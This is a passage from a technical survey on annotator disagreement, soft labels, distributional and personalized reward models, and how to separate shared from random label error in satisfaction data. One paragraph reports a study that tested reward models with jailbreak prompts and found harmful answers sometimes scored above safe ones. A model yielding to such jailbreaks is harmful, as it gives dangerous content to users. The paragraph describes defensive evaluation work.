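The argument is strongest when annotators report their own reactions to a text. If 40% of readers find a joke offensive, no other fact about the joke makes them wrong, and a single label of "not offensive" misdescribes how people react to it.

When annotators guess a user's satisfaction, there is a correct answer, but their disagreement is still useful because it suggests that the text doesn't determine that answer.

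However, the share of annotators who choose a label can differ from the probability that the label is true. Suppose every annotator correctly judges that a user is 60% likely to be dissatisfied. They will all choose "dissatisfied", but that label has a 40% chance of being wrong. In Labat and colleagues' customer service experiment, annotators agreed almost perfectly about gratitude, yet customers confirmed only about a third of those labels. So while a split vote is fair evidence that a message is ambiguous, a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence that it is clear.

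Knowing who disagreed can also help. Li and colleagues found that annotators who resembled a post's author matched the author's labels slightly better than other annotators did. A developer who records which annotator cast each vote could give more weight to people who read a particular kind of user well, but the aim would still be to find a single right answer.

### Training on the whole vote

The simplest method replaces the majority label with the share of votes, called a soft label. For the two-to-one split over "Great, it broke again", the target becomes 1/3 instead of 0, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model predicts p = 1/3. Storing the three votes as separate examples gives the same average loss, so a developer can keep the information without changing the training method. In an experiment on images, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that models trained on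 labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes did as well as models trained on soft labels, and better when there were few annotators. The calibration error, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies, was 0.019 for both methods and 0.082 for majority labels.

Majority voting exaggerates how much readers agree. If each reader independently has a 60% chance of interpreting a message as satisfied, the majority will do so about 65% of the time with three readers and 85% with 25. Adding annotators moves the majority result further from 60%, while the share of votes for "satisfied" stays near 60%.

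*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on three datasets: politeness ratings, hard-to-classify images, and pairs of sentences in which annotators judged whether one followed from the other. Soft labels reduced the distance (KL divergence) between the models' predictions and the annotators' votes by 32% on the images, 16% on politeness and 13% on the sentence pairs. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

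*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) objects that such studies omit label smoothing, an alternative that needs no extra votes. The objection applies to Singh and colleagues, but *Same Target, Different Basins* included label smoothing, and models trained with it predicted the annotators' votes clearly less well than models trained on soft labels. The votes therefore carry information about which items are ambiguous, at least for images with many annotators each.

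### Predicting each annotator

Another method gives the model a separate output for each annotator, or adds the annotator's identity to the input. The Learning with Disagreements shared task is a competition that tests both this method and the prediction of vote shares. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, for which 15 teams submitted predictions. One of the four datasets has about 7,000 replies rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6, and another has 18,778 social media exchanges in nine languages, labelled ironic or not.

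The organisers compared each system with a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer:

| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, spread of ratings | Wasserstein distance, in scale points | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Sarcasm, each annotator's rating | distance as a share of the scale | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Irony, spread of labels | Manhattan distance | 0.42 | 0.52 |
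| Irony, each annotator's label | error rate | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Systems learned a good deal about how annotators rate sarcasm but much less about how individuals label irony. Only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline on irony. In that team's own tests, examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped greatly, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference.

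The competition measured only how well systems predicted annotators' judgements. The people who wrote the sarcastic replies had also rated their own sarcasm, but the organisers did not rank systems on how well they predicted those ratings. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show whether the systems can predict a new person's judgements.

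People with unusual opinions have the most to gain from this approach, but current methods predict their answers worst. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets. The squared prediction error rose by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale for each standard deviation by which an annotator's disagreement with others exceeded the average. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is an increase of 0.4. The number of items an annotator had labelled made no significant difference. Some of the dissenters may have been hard to predict because they were careless and answered at random.

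### One score for a firm split and a mild preference

Pairwise training loses information even when a developer keeps every vote. Suppose 60% of users always prefer code with an explanation and 40% always prefer code alone. Each user makes one comparison. If g is the gap between the two scores, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L(g) = -0.6\log\sigma(g) - 0.4\log\sigma(-g)$$

It is lowest where σ(g) = 0.6, so

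$$g = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

The data and the gap would be the same if all users were alike and mildly preferred the explanation, each choosing it 60% of the time. If annotators infer the labels, the same data could also arise when every user firmly prefers the explanation and the annotators get 40% of the comparisons wrong.

In the first situation, the assistant should give different users different replies. In the second, either reply will do. In the third, the developer needs more or better labels. But the reward model gives the policy the same reward difference, 0.41, in all three. If the two replies start out equally likely and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the best policy favours the explanation by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and gives it 98% of the time, so when users are firmly split, two in five will almost always get the reply they dislike.

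Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". They proved that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training on randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The rule doesn't account for how much each choice matters to the person making it. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else. If mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by ten points for the other 20%, average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons.

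They also proved that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Graded labels, such as Peng and colleagues' satisfaction levels, have an advantage here because an average grade reflects how strongly people feel, within the limits of the scale.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that response a beats response b is

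$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60/40 split makes the fraction 0.25. The means could be 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 apart with a combined spread of 10. One pair cannot settle which, so the model has to work it out from how each response fares against others.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model was trained on both kinds of pairs without labels to distinguish them. It attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the responses themselves, compared with 89% when trained on the helpfulness pairs alone and 77% on the harmlessness pairs alone. The lower percentage for the combined data showed that the model had detected the mixture.

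They then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. A distributional model did so for 32.1% when the researchers compared average scores, but for only 13.4% when they compared the first percentile of each response's scores, which penalises responses that might be very bad. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The gain in safety goes beyond fitting the annotators, but it came from the cautious scoring rule. The mixed instructions in this dataset are also a much cleaner source of disagreement than different readings of sarcasm.

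*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied disagreement in two ordinary preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded cases with only slight preferences. They attributed most of the divergence to taste or to vague prompts. Length played a part in about 40% of diverging pairs, while factual and other errors played a part in 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. But the researchers assigned these causes by examining the examples, so a careless choice between a long response and a short one could easily pass for a disagreement about length.

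Ordinary reward models scored two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagreed about them as when they agreed. For one model that predicted helpfulness scores, the average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they had strong opposite preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained a distributional model that also used ties and distinguished slight from strong preferences. On MultiPref, its AUC for identifying pairs with diverging preferences was 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model and 0.5 for guessing. Its accuracy at predicting which response an annotator preferred was 66.4%, compared with 66.3% for the Bradley-Terry model. The accuracy of an older distributional method, based on Siththaranjan and colleagues' work, was only 53.3%.

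Modelling the spread therefore did not make the reward model better at choosing responses, but it helped the researchers find problems in a benchmark. They used a distributional model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, which uses a language model to judge responses to real users' requests. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied.

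### Reward models that take the user into account

If users want different things, a reward model can take the user as an input. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, build each user's reward from a small number of shared scoring functions:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

The functions φ might correspond to brevity or warmth, although the method learns them from data without naming them. The weights λ are specific to user i. A new user compares pairs of responses, and the system picks each pair to reduce its remaining uncertainty about that user's weights. In the example of divided users, a positive weight on explanation would describe the 60% and a negative weight the 40%, so neither group would have to accept an average.

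In a small study, 28 people each made 15 such comparisons and preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. Personalization thus improved the responses for users as well as the fit to labels, but this result depended on asking users directly. If observers supply the labels, a personalized model can make their errors worse. When a user habitually gives deadpan praise, almost every observer label may be wrong in the same direction, and the model would learn that this user enjoys replies that fail.

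Other results are mixed. For Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, a language model wrote pairs of responses of similar general quality, of which only one met a particular user's stated needs. Human checkers confirmed the difference. The researchers compared four personalized methods with a plain Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model:

| Accuracy (%) | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
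|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| GPO | 58.8 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| PAL | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |

Two methods gained 6 to 10 points on two of the topics and nothing on the third, while PAL was no better than guessing. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 72% and 76% with no information about the user, higher than any of these methods, though it had also written the responses, which may have helped it. The benchmark has only one question per user, which puts methods that learn from a user's history at a disadvantage.

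Real users' histories are also short, with medians of five and seven conversations per user in the two datasets of real preferences in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025). In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) address this by training a shared starting point whose weights can be adjusted with a few examples, with extra emphasis on users who are hard to learn. Grouping similar people is simpler but helped little in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), where giving two groups of annotators their own reward models raised accuracy from 52.1% to 53.2% and 52.7%. Many other tests use artificial users. In the three benchmarks that *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as widely used, researchers constructed or simulated the users' preferences, and models are scored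 on how accurately they predict them.

### Carelessness that looks like perspective

The main objection to all these methods is that a careless vote looks the same as a dissenting one. If 20% of annotators click at random, a plain complaint will get 10% "satisfied" votes, just as it would if a tenth of readers sincerely saw it that way. A model trained on vote shares would learn these random votes as if they were opinions. Inoshita's results on irony suggest that this is a practical problem, since correcting for careless annotation removed much of the apparent ambiguity.

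Perspectivists can answer that people with similar backgrounds tend to dissent on the same items, while careless votes are scattered. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) turns this into a statistical model. It assumes that each group of annotators has its own correct answer to each item, and that each annotator gives either the group's answer or an arbitrary one, with the rate of arbitrary answers varying by annotator. Fitting the model gives estimates of the groups' answers and each annotator's error rate.

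Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, labelling 500 items with five labels per item. The model's estimates of each annotator's carefulness correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct answer for everyone. Small groups' answers were harder to recover. With a tenth of the labels random and disagreement on a fifth of the items, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the answers of a group that made up 30% of annotators, but even fifteen were not enough for a group that made up 10%.

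On real politeness ratings, models trained on the cleaned labels predicted each group's votes better than models trained on raw votes or majority labels. On offensiveness ratings, the models did not differ significantly. The test used new annotators, which makes it harder than the shared task, but it still measures only how well the models match annotators.

When annotators guess a user's state, a consistent pattern of disagreement shows that they were not careless, but it does not show that both answers are valid. If American annotators recognise a user's sarcasm and Indian annotators do not, or the reverse, *NUTMEG* would preserve both answers, although only one can be right. Annotators can also disagree consistently because some rate more strictly than others, even when they read the message the same way.

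Explanations can help separate annotators' errors from real differences. For one of the shared task's datasets, four annotators gave a reason for each label and later judged whether each label and reason were valid. This required 7,732 extra judgements for 500 items. An annotator who misreads sarcasm could also still give a plausible reason. Asking the same people to label the items again after a delay would reveal careless mistakes, but not misreadings they hold consistently.

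### Acting on an uncertain label

A developer who knows that a label is uncertain can leave the example out, give it less weight, train on the share of votes each label received, or have the assistant ask the user. These choices can change what a reward model learns about a kind of reply.

Suppose a kind of reply satisfies 60 users out of 100. Of the other 40, half complain plainly and half respond with sarcasm. Annotators read the satisfied users and plain complaints correctly but split two to one on every sarcastic message. The table shows the share of satisfied users that the reward model would learn, depending on whether the majority recognises the sarcasm:

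| Treatment of split votes | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use the majority label | 60% | 80% |
| Give the majority label one third of the usual weight | 69% | 77% |
| Train on the vote shares | 67% | 73% |
| Leave the example out | 75% | 75% |
| Ask the user, who answers truthfully | 60% | 60% |

Leaving out uncertain examples removes half the failures here and none of the successes, so it is less cautious than it seems. It would be harmless if split votes were equally common among satisfied and dissatisfied users. Sarcasm makes that unlikely, so vote shares are the better default for a developer who cannot ask the users. They limit the damage when the majority is wrong, but they are somewhat less accurate when it is right.

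A reward model can also abstain later, when it scores the policy's new replies. If the predicted spread is wide, the developer can treat two replies as tied, so that neither becomes more likely, or score each reply at a low percentile of its predicted distribution, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive examples from training or handling them separately. A low percentile makes sense when the spread is wide because the reply would serve some users badly. But if the spread is wide because annotators struggled to interpret the follow-up messages, a low percentile penalises the reply for provoking ambiguous reactions, even if users liked it.

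Asking the user is the only option that adds information about them. After "Great, it broke again", the assistant could ask whether the script is still failing, which would help with the repair and also provide a self-report. Too many questions would annoy people, so it makes sense to ask mostly when annotators or labelling models disagree, as Shenfeld and colleagues' system chooses the comparisons where its uncertainty is highest. The developer should also ask a few users at random, because a "thanks" that everyone misreads the same way would produce no disagreement and so never trigger a question.

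Training may discourage the assistant from asking, though. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score responses to vague requests out of 10, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A developer who wants an assistant to ask about uncertain cases would first have to correct that bias in the reward.

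## How to find out whether label errors are random or shared

A developer deciding whether to buy more labels needs to know how much of the error in the dataset is random and how much is shared, which agreement between annotators cannot show.

### Same kappa, different accuracy

Suppose half of 1,000 users are satisfied, and two annotators label the same message from each user. In one label set, each annotator independently misreads 20% of the messages. In the other, 30% of the messages look satisfied when the user is not, or the reverse. Each annotator picks up the apparent meaning 80% of the time, and so labels the user behind a misleading message correctly only by misreading it.

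Both sets contain 340 messages that both annotators call satisfied, 340 that both call dissatisfied and 320 on which they differ.

| | Independent errors | Misleading messages |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One annotator is right about the user | 80% | 62% |
| Labels that both annotators chose are right | 94% | 68% |
| The majority of a very large panel is right | 100% | 70% |

Adding annotators would not reveal the difference, because the voting patterns would be the same in both sets however many there were. Checking a model against outside observers, as Shoaeinaeini and colleagues did with their satisfaction judges, would not reveal it either if the model and the observers misread the same users. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and language models, allows for both explanations. As judgements come in, it updates the probability that a label is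 correct together with the probability that the judges share a bias.

### Estimating accuracy without the truth

Some methods estimate accuracy from labels alone, but they have to assume something about the errors. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* derives its square-root limit on annotators' accuracy from the fact that two annotators who are both right must agree. It also assumes that one annotator being right never makes the other less likely to be right, so the probability that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. The limit is 82% for both label sets above, while the actual accuracies are 80% and 62%.

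The paper also gives a lower limit on a model's accuracy, which is the model's rate of agreement with the annotators' merged label. The limit holds if, when the merged label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. With yes-or-no labels, the model would have to be right about at least half of the messages that the majority gets wrong. A reward model that has learned the annotators' shared mistakes doesn't meet this condition. In the set with misleading messages, a model that always found the apparent meaning would match a large panel's majority every time, so its "lower limit" would be 100%, although it would be right about only 70% of users. The paper concludes from its two limits that several models for sentiment and for logical inference are probably more accurate than the average annotator, but this conclusion holds only if those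 models don't share the annotators' errors.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) estimated how many agreed labels are due to luck in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*. Their model assumes that annotators always agree on easy items and flip coins on hard ones. If two annotators disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, they have probably agreed by luck on about 100 others, which is about 11% of the 900 agreed labels. With 95% confidence, the share could be as high as 13.8%, even though kappa is 0.8.

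If five annotators all agreed on 660 items, their kappa would be lower, about 0.64, but the labels they agreed on would be more reliable. Five annotators guessing at random between two labels would all agree only one time in 16, so at most 5% of the 660 agreements would be due to chance. High overall agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable subset. But the model treats every easy item as correctly labelled, so if all five annotators mistook "Thanks anyway" for satisfaction, it would count as an easy item with a correct label.

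Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare several imperfect tests for a disease, using models closely related to Dawid and Skene's. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring dependence between tests can bias estimates of their accuracy. Statisticians can add dependence to the model, but they have to choose its form. In simulations described in *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, different forms gave substantially different accuracy estimates, and with ten or fewer tests researchers could rarely tell from the data which form was right. One solution the paper discusses is a partial gold standard, which means giving some of the patients a more trustworthy test.

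### What a trusted subset reveals

Researchers who study language models as judges often have trusted answers, which let them measure shared error directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five open-weight models, each with two prompts, choose the better response in 1,133 pairs with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. If ρ̄ is that correlation and n the number of judges, the number of independent judges that would supply the same statistical information is

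$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

For these ten judges it is about 3.5.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

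Some of those 51 may be errors in the reference answers, since a wrong reference answer makes every correct judge look wrong at once. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of their reference labels to test this effect, the estimated correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. Users' reports of their own feelings are probably wrong more than 10% of the time, so a study that uses them as the trusted subset also has to measure how reliable they are.

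### Asking the same annotator twice

Repeated labels from one annotator separate carelessness from settled opinion. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define an annotator's primary label as the one they would give most often if they could judge an item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Suppose they depart from it with probability p each time. With yes-or-no labels, two answers differ when exactly one of them departs, so the rate of self-disagreement r and the value of p are

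$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Their largest dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million online comments that annotators labelled toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that 55–60% of annotators called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes p about 0.18. Across the whole dataset, p averaged 0.12.

The next step is to remove these departures from the votes, using the inversion formula from noise-robust learning with both error rates set to p. A comment with 60% "toxic" votes ends up with about 65%. Gordon and colleagues then scored an ideal classifier that always gives the majority label. Its AUC is 1 against majority labels, but it was 0.70 against annotators' individual votes and 0.73 against the corrected votes. Most of the disagreement therefore came from annotators' stable but different views of what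 is toxic, not from carelessness. A real classifier had an AUC of 0.97 against majority labels and 0.73 against the corrected votes.

The correction is approximate. For 577 comments, some annotators had given three or more labels, so Gordon and colleagues could take each annotator's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in AUC when applied to single labels from the same people.

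Annotators are less consistent on some other subjective tasks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence and later labelled the same material again. Their labels agreed with their own earlier labels at an alpha of 0.44 and with other annotators' labels at about 0.32. If alpha is treated loosely as a share of variance, 0.56 of the variance comes from annotators' inconsistency with themselves and only about 0.12 from stable differences between annotators. Some of the inconsistency may reflect learning, since the annotators gained experience between the two rounds.

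When annotators guess a user's satisfaction, though, a settled opinion may be a settled mistake, which a retest cannot reveal.

### Asking users, and asking them again

Self-reports from some of the users reveal errors that annotators share. If annotators' errors were independent and users' reports were accurate, an annotator would agree with users more than with another annotator. In Labat and colleagues' customer service experiment, annotators agreed with each other more than with users. This means either that annotators share errors or that self-reports are less reliable than a single annotator's labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in automated grading, where two different kinds of judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

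*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) shows how to collect self-reports from chatbot users. Eleven people held 200 conversations with language models. They could mark a change of mood at any turn, and they reviewed those marks in the same session. Eleven other models then tried to predict which of 20 emotions the users had marked. Ten of them had F1 scores between 0.13 and 0.14. The models may all have missed the same things, or the users may have marked their moods so erratically that nobody could have predicted them. Repeated self-reports would help decide between these explanations.

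Researchers who ask people about their feelings several times a day seldom report how reliable the answers are, according to *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*. Asking users the same question twice gives an estimate of reliability, but the estimate depends on the delay. If the second question comes after ten minutes, users may repeat an answer they remember, which makes their reports look more reliable than they are. After a day, they may have forgotten the conversation or changed their minds, and the reports then look less reliable than they are. Using both delays gives a range that probably contains the true reliability.

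Repeating a measurement cannot reveal a consistent bias, such as a user's habit of giving polite ratings. Later behaviour is a partly independent check, because politeness is unlikely to affect whether someone has to return to the same problem the next day. But a user may stay away either because the problem is solved or because they have given up. Later behaviour also provides no check if the annotators have already seen it, as they have when a user rephrases a question in the conversation they are labelling.

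### More items or more labels per item

With a fixed budget, a developer can label many items once or fewer items several times. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that one label per item is best for finding the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers, once the budget is large enough. The expected gap between the classifiers' scores is proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the share of labels that are correct. If q is 0.8, a majority vote of three labels per item widens the gap by a factor of 1.32. Labelling three times as many items once instead reduces the random error in the measured gap by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which improves the comparison more.

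*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers fitted a simulation to real ratings of toxic and offensive posts, and compared an ideal model with a slightly worse one. When they scored each model by how far its average answer was from the raters' average, a fixed total number of ratings gave the most reliable comparison with as many as 100 ratings per item. Even with 1,000 items, a reliable comparison needed at least 25 raters per item. But when they only counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

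These results are compatible because the goals differ. One label is weak but usable evidence about a single right answer, but estimating the average opinion of an item takes many opinions. Both sets of calculations also treat ratings of different items as unrelated, although one person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this in toxicity ratings made in batches, and the number of labels needed to compare two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

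For training, one label per conversation is usually the better starting point. By Angluin and Laird's arithmetic, a label with a 20% chance of being wrong is worth 0.36 of a perfect one. A majority vote of three such labels is wrong 10.4% of the time and is worth 0.63, but it needs three times as many labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also favours single labels when examples are cheap and annotators are good enough. Experimental results are mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite one experiment in which repeated labels helped decision trees when the labels were very noisy, and another in which single labels worked better for fine-tuning language models. In *ActiveLab* (2023), which used an algorithm to choose which examples to relabel, relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

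This arithmetic doesn't cover shared error, where the choice is between cheap labels and better ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced weak labels at $0.10 and good ones at $1 on five yes-or-no tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, and buying only good ones worked best above $1,024. If self-reports cost ten times as much as observer labels, a developer with a large budget may do better to buy only self-reports.

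### A worked study design

A study that measures both kinds of error needs four sets of data:

- **Items:** 600 conversations, each from a different user, half about code and half asking for explanations. The developer picks users at random and follows up with those who don't answer, because people who answer surveys readily may also be easier to read.
- **Observers:** five per conversation, drawn from a pool of 100, who read the follow-up message and rate the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5. A month later they rate 100 of the conversations again.
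- **Self-reports:** every user's own rating on the same scale, straight after the conversation. The developer asks 150 users again after ten minutes and another 150 the next day.
- **Behaviour:** whether the user came back with the same problem within a week, which observers are not told.

Suppose the study gives these correlations:

| Ratings compared | Symbol | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two observers, same conversation | ρ₁ | 0.30 |
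| One observer, a month apart | ρ_repeat | 0.55 |
| One user, asked twice | ρ_self | 0.75 after ten minutes, 0.65 after a day |
| Average of five observers, and the user | r | 0.40 |

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the five observers' average a reliability, ρ₅, of 0.68. The correlation between the observers' common reading and the user's state is then

$$v = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_5\,\rho_{\text{self}}}}$$

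which is 0.56 with the ten-minute figure and 0.60 with the next-day figure. Taking 0.58, the developer can divide the variance of a single observer's rating into the four parts of Chew and colleagues' model:

| Part of the rating | Formula | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| The user's state | ρ₁v² | 0.10 |
| Misreading that observers share | ρ₁(1 − v²) | 0.20 |
| One observer's lasting tendencies | ρ_repeat − ρ₁ | 0.25 |
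| Momentary error | 1 − ρ_repeat | 0.45 |

Most of the error here is random, so more observers would help at first. But five observers bring the labels' correlation with users' states to 0.48, and an unlimited number would bring it only to 0.58. To raise it further, the developer would need a better question, more context or more self-reports.

With 600 users, chance could move the estimate of v by about 0.10 either way. That is precise enough to rule out a v of 0.9. Most of the uncertainty comes from r, so halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many users, and extra observers would barely reduce it.

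Behaviour gives a second estimate that does not depend on ρ_self. If the three measures have unrelated errors, the correlation between the observers' average and the user's state is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_{\text{observers, users}} \times r_{\text{observers, behaviour}}}{r_{\text{users, behaviour}}}}$$

Suppose users' not coming back correlates at 0.17 with the observers' average and 0.30 with self-reports. The formula gives √(0.40 × 0.17 / 0.30) = 0.48, and dividing by √0.68 gives a v of 0.58, the same as the first estimate. A much higher value would suggest that the self-reports contain a consistent bias, such as politeness, and that observers read users better than the first estimate implied. This check is rough because a small correlation with behaviour is hard to measure precisely.

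The developer compares users' and observers' average ratings for each kind of reply to find out whether the misreadings would also distort a reward model's ranking of replies. If users rate code and explanations equally, at 3.4, while observers give them 3.9 and 3.5, observers overrate code by 0.4 points relative to explanations, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn to score code higher. This comparison works even when self-reports are noisy, because their random errors average out over 300 users per group. If the difference between the observers' average and the user's own rating typically varies by about one point, the margin of error on the 0.4-point gap is about 0.16.

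## Whether feedback inferred from conversations improves models

Labels inferred from users' reactions can improve a model even if many of the labels are wrong, so their error rate alone does not show whether they are worth training on. Meta and the code editor Cursor already use such reactions in production. Researchers have also extracted reactions from public chat logs, trained models on them and checked whether the models improved. Their results conflict, largely because they disagree about how to measure improvement.

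The work rests on an assumption about why users react at all. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for personalising language models, writes it as an inequality. If R is the user's satisfaction with a reply to the original request, then for messages that contain feedback

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{reply after the message}) - R(\text{reply before it})\right] > 0$$

On average, users send follow-up messages to get a reply they will like better. In a single conversation, the next reply may not be an improvement, because the model may misunderstand the user or the user may be moving on to the next step of the task.

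### Extracting feedback from chat logs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues began their 2024 study by counting feedback by hand. They took the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats, and kept the 223 that were in English and not offensive. One researcher found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of these conversations. Users rephrased a request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, pointed out an error and corrected it 18 times, pointed out an error without correcting it 13 times, and gave praise 9 times. A second annotator labeled part of the sample, and the two agreed on what counted as feedback with a kappa of 0.65.

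The researchers then had a language model, Mixtral, look for feedback in the same five categories. It returned 134 pieces of feedback, of which 58 matched the manual annotations, and only 38 of those were in the right category. But it never confused praise with complaints, and some of its errors are debatable. For example, after a chatbot explained how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the annotator considered it a new question.

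Mixtral did far worse without the categories. When asked only to find passages that revealed the user's satisfaction and rate them from 1 to 5, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the manual annotations. Many were the user's original request, written before any reply. Asking for a confidence score did not help filter the results, because Mixtral gave 96% of them the top score.

Later extraction methods use more detailed definitions. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction in WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. GPT-4's agreement with human experts (kappa) was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

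*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) set a harder test by labelling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of the authors agreed with a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on six classes (the five categories plus "no feedback"). GPT-4o-mini chose the right class for only 49% of messages. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback contained none. The two authors agreed at least as well as most annotators of satisfaction do, so most of the error came from the classifier. But they were judging the type of message, which is easier than judging how the user felt.

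Researchers also disagree about what some messages mean. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classify requests for clarification as negative, while Peng and colleagues, who took their examples from WildChat, count relevant follow-up questions as "positive engagement". The user who asked about running the chatbot at home could therefore count as dissatisfied in one dataset and satisfied in the other.

One reason for stretching the definition is that open praise is rare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from the full collection, with about 15 negative for every positive. Satisfied users mostly say nothing, and CausalRM and ImplicitRM try to correct for this missing feedback. Peng and colleagues instead relabelled some neutral messages as positive if the user had praised a reply on the same topic within two turns. This added about 12,000 positive examples, based on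 a check of 20 examples, 18 of which supported the idea.

### Liu and colleagues' mixed results

Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints help a model write better replies. They took requests whose original replies had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once given only the request and once also given the original reply and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two new replies. On LMSYS conversations, the reply written using the complaint won only 19% of the time, or 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint. On WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%.

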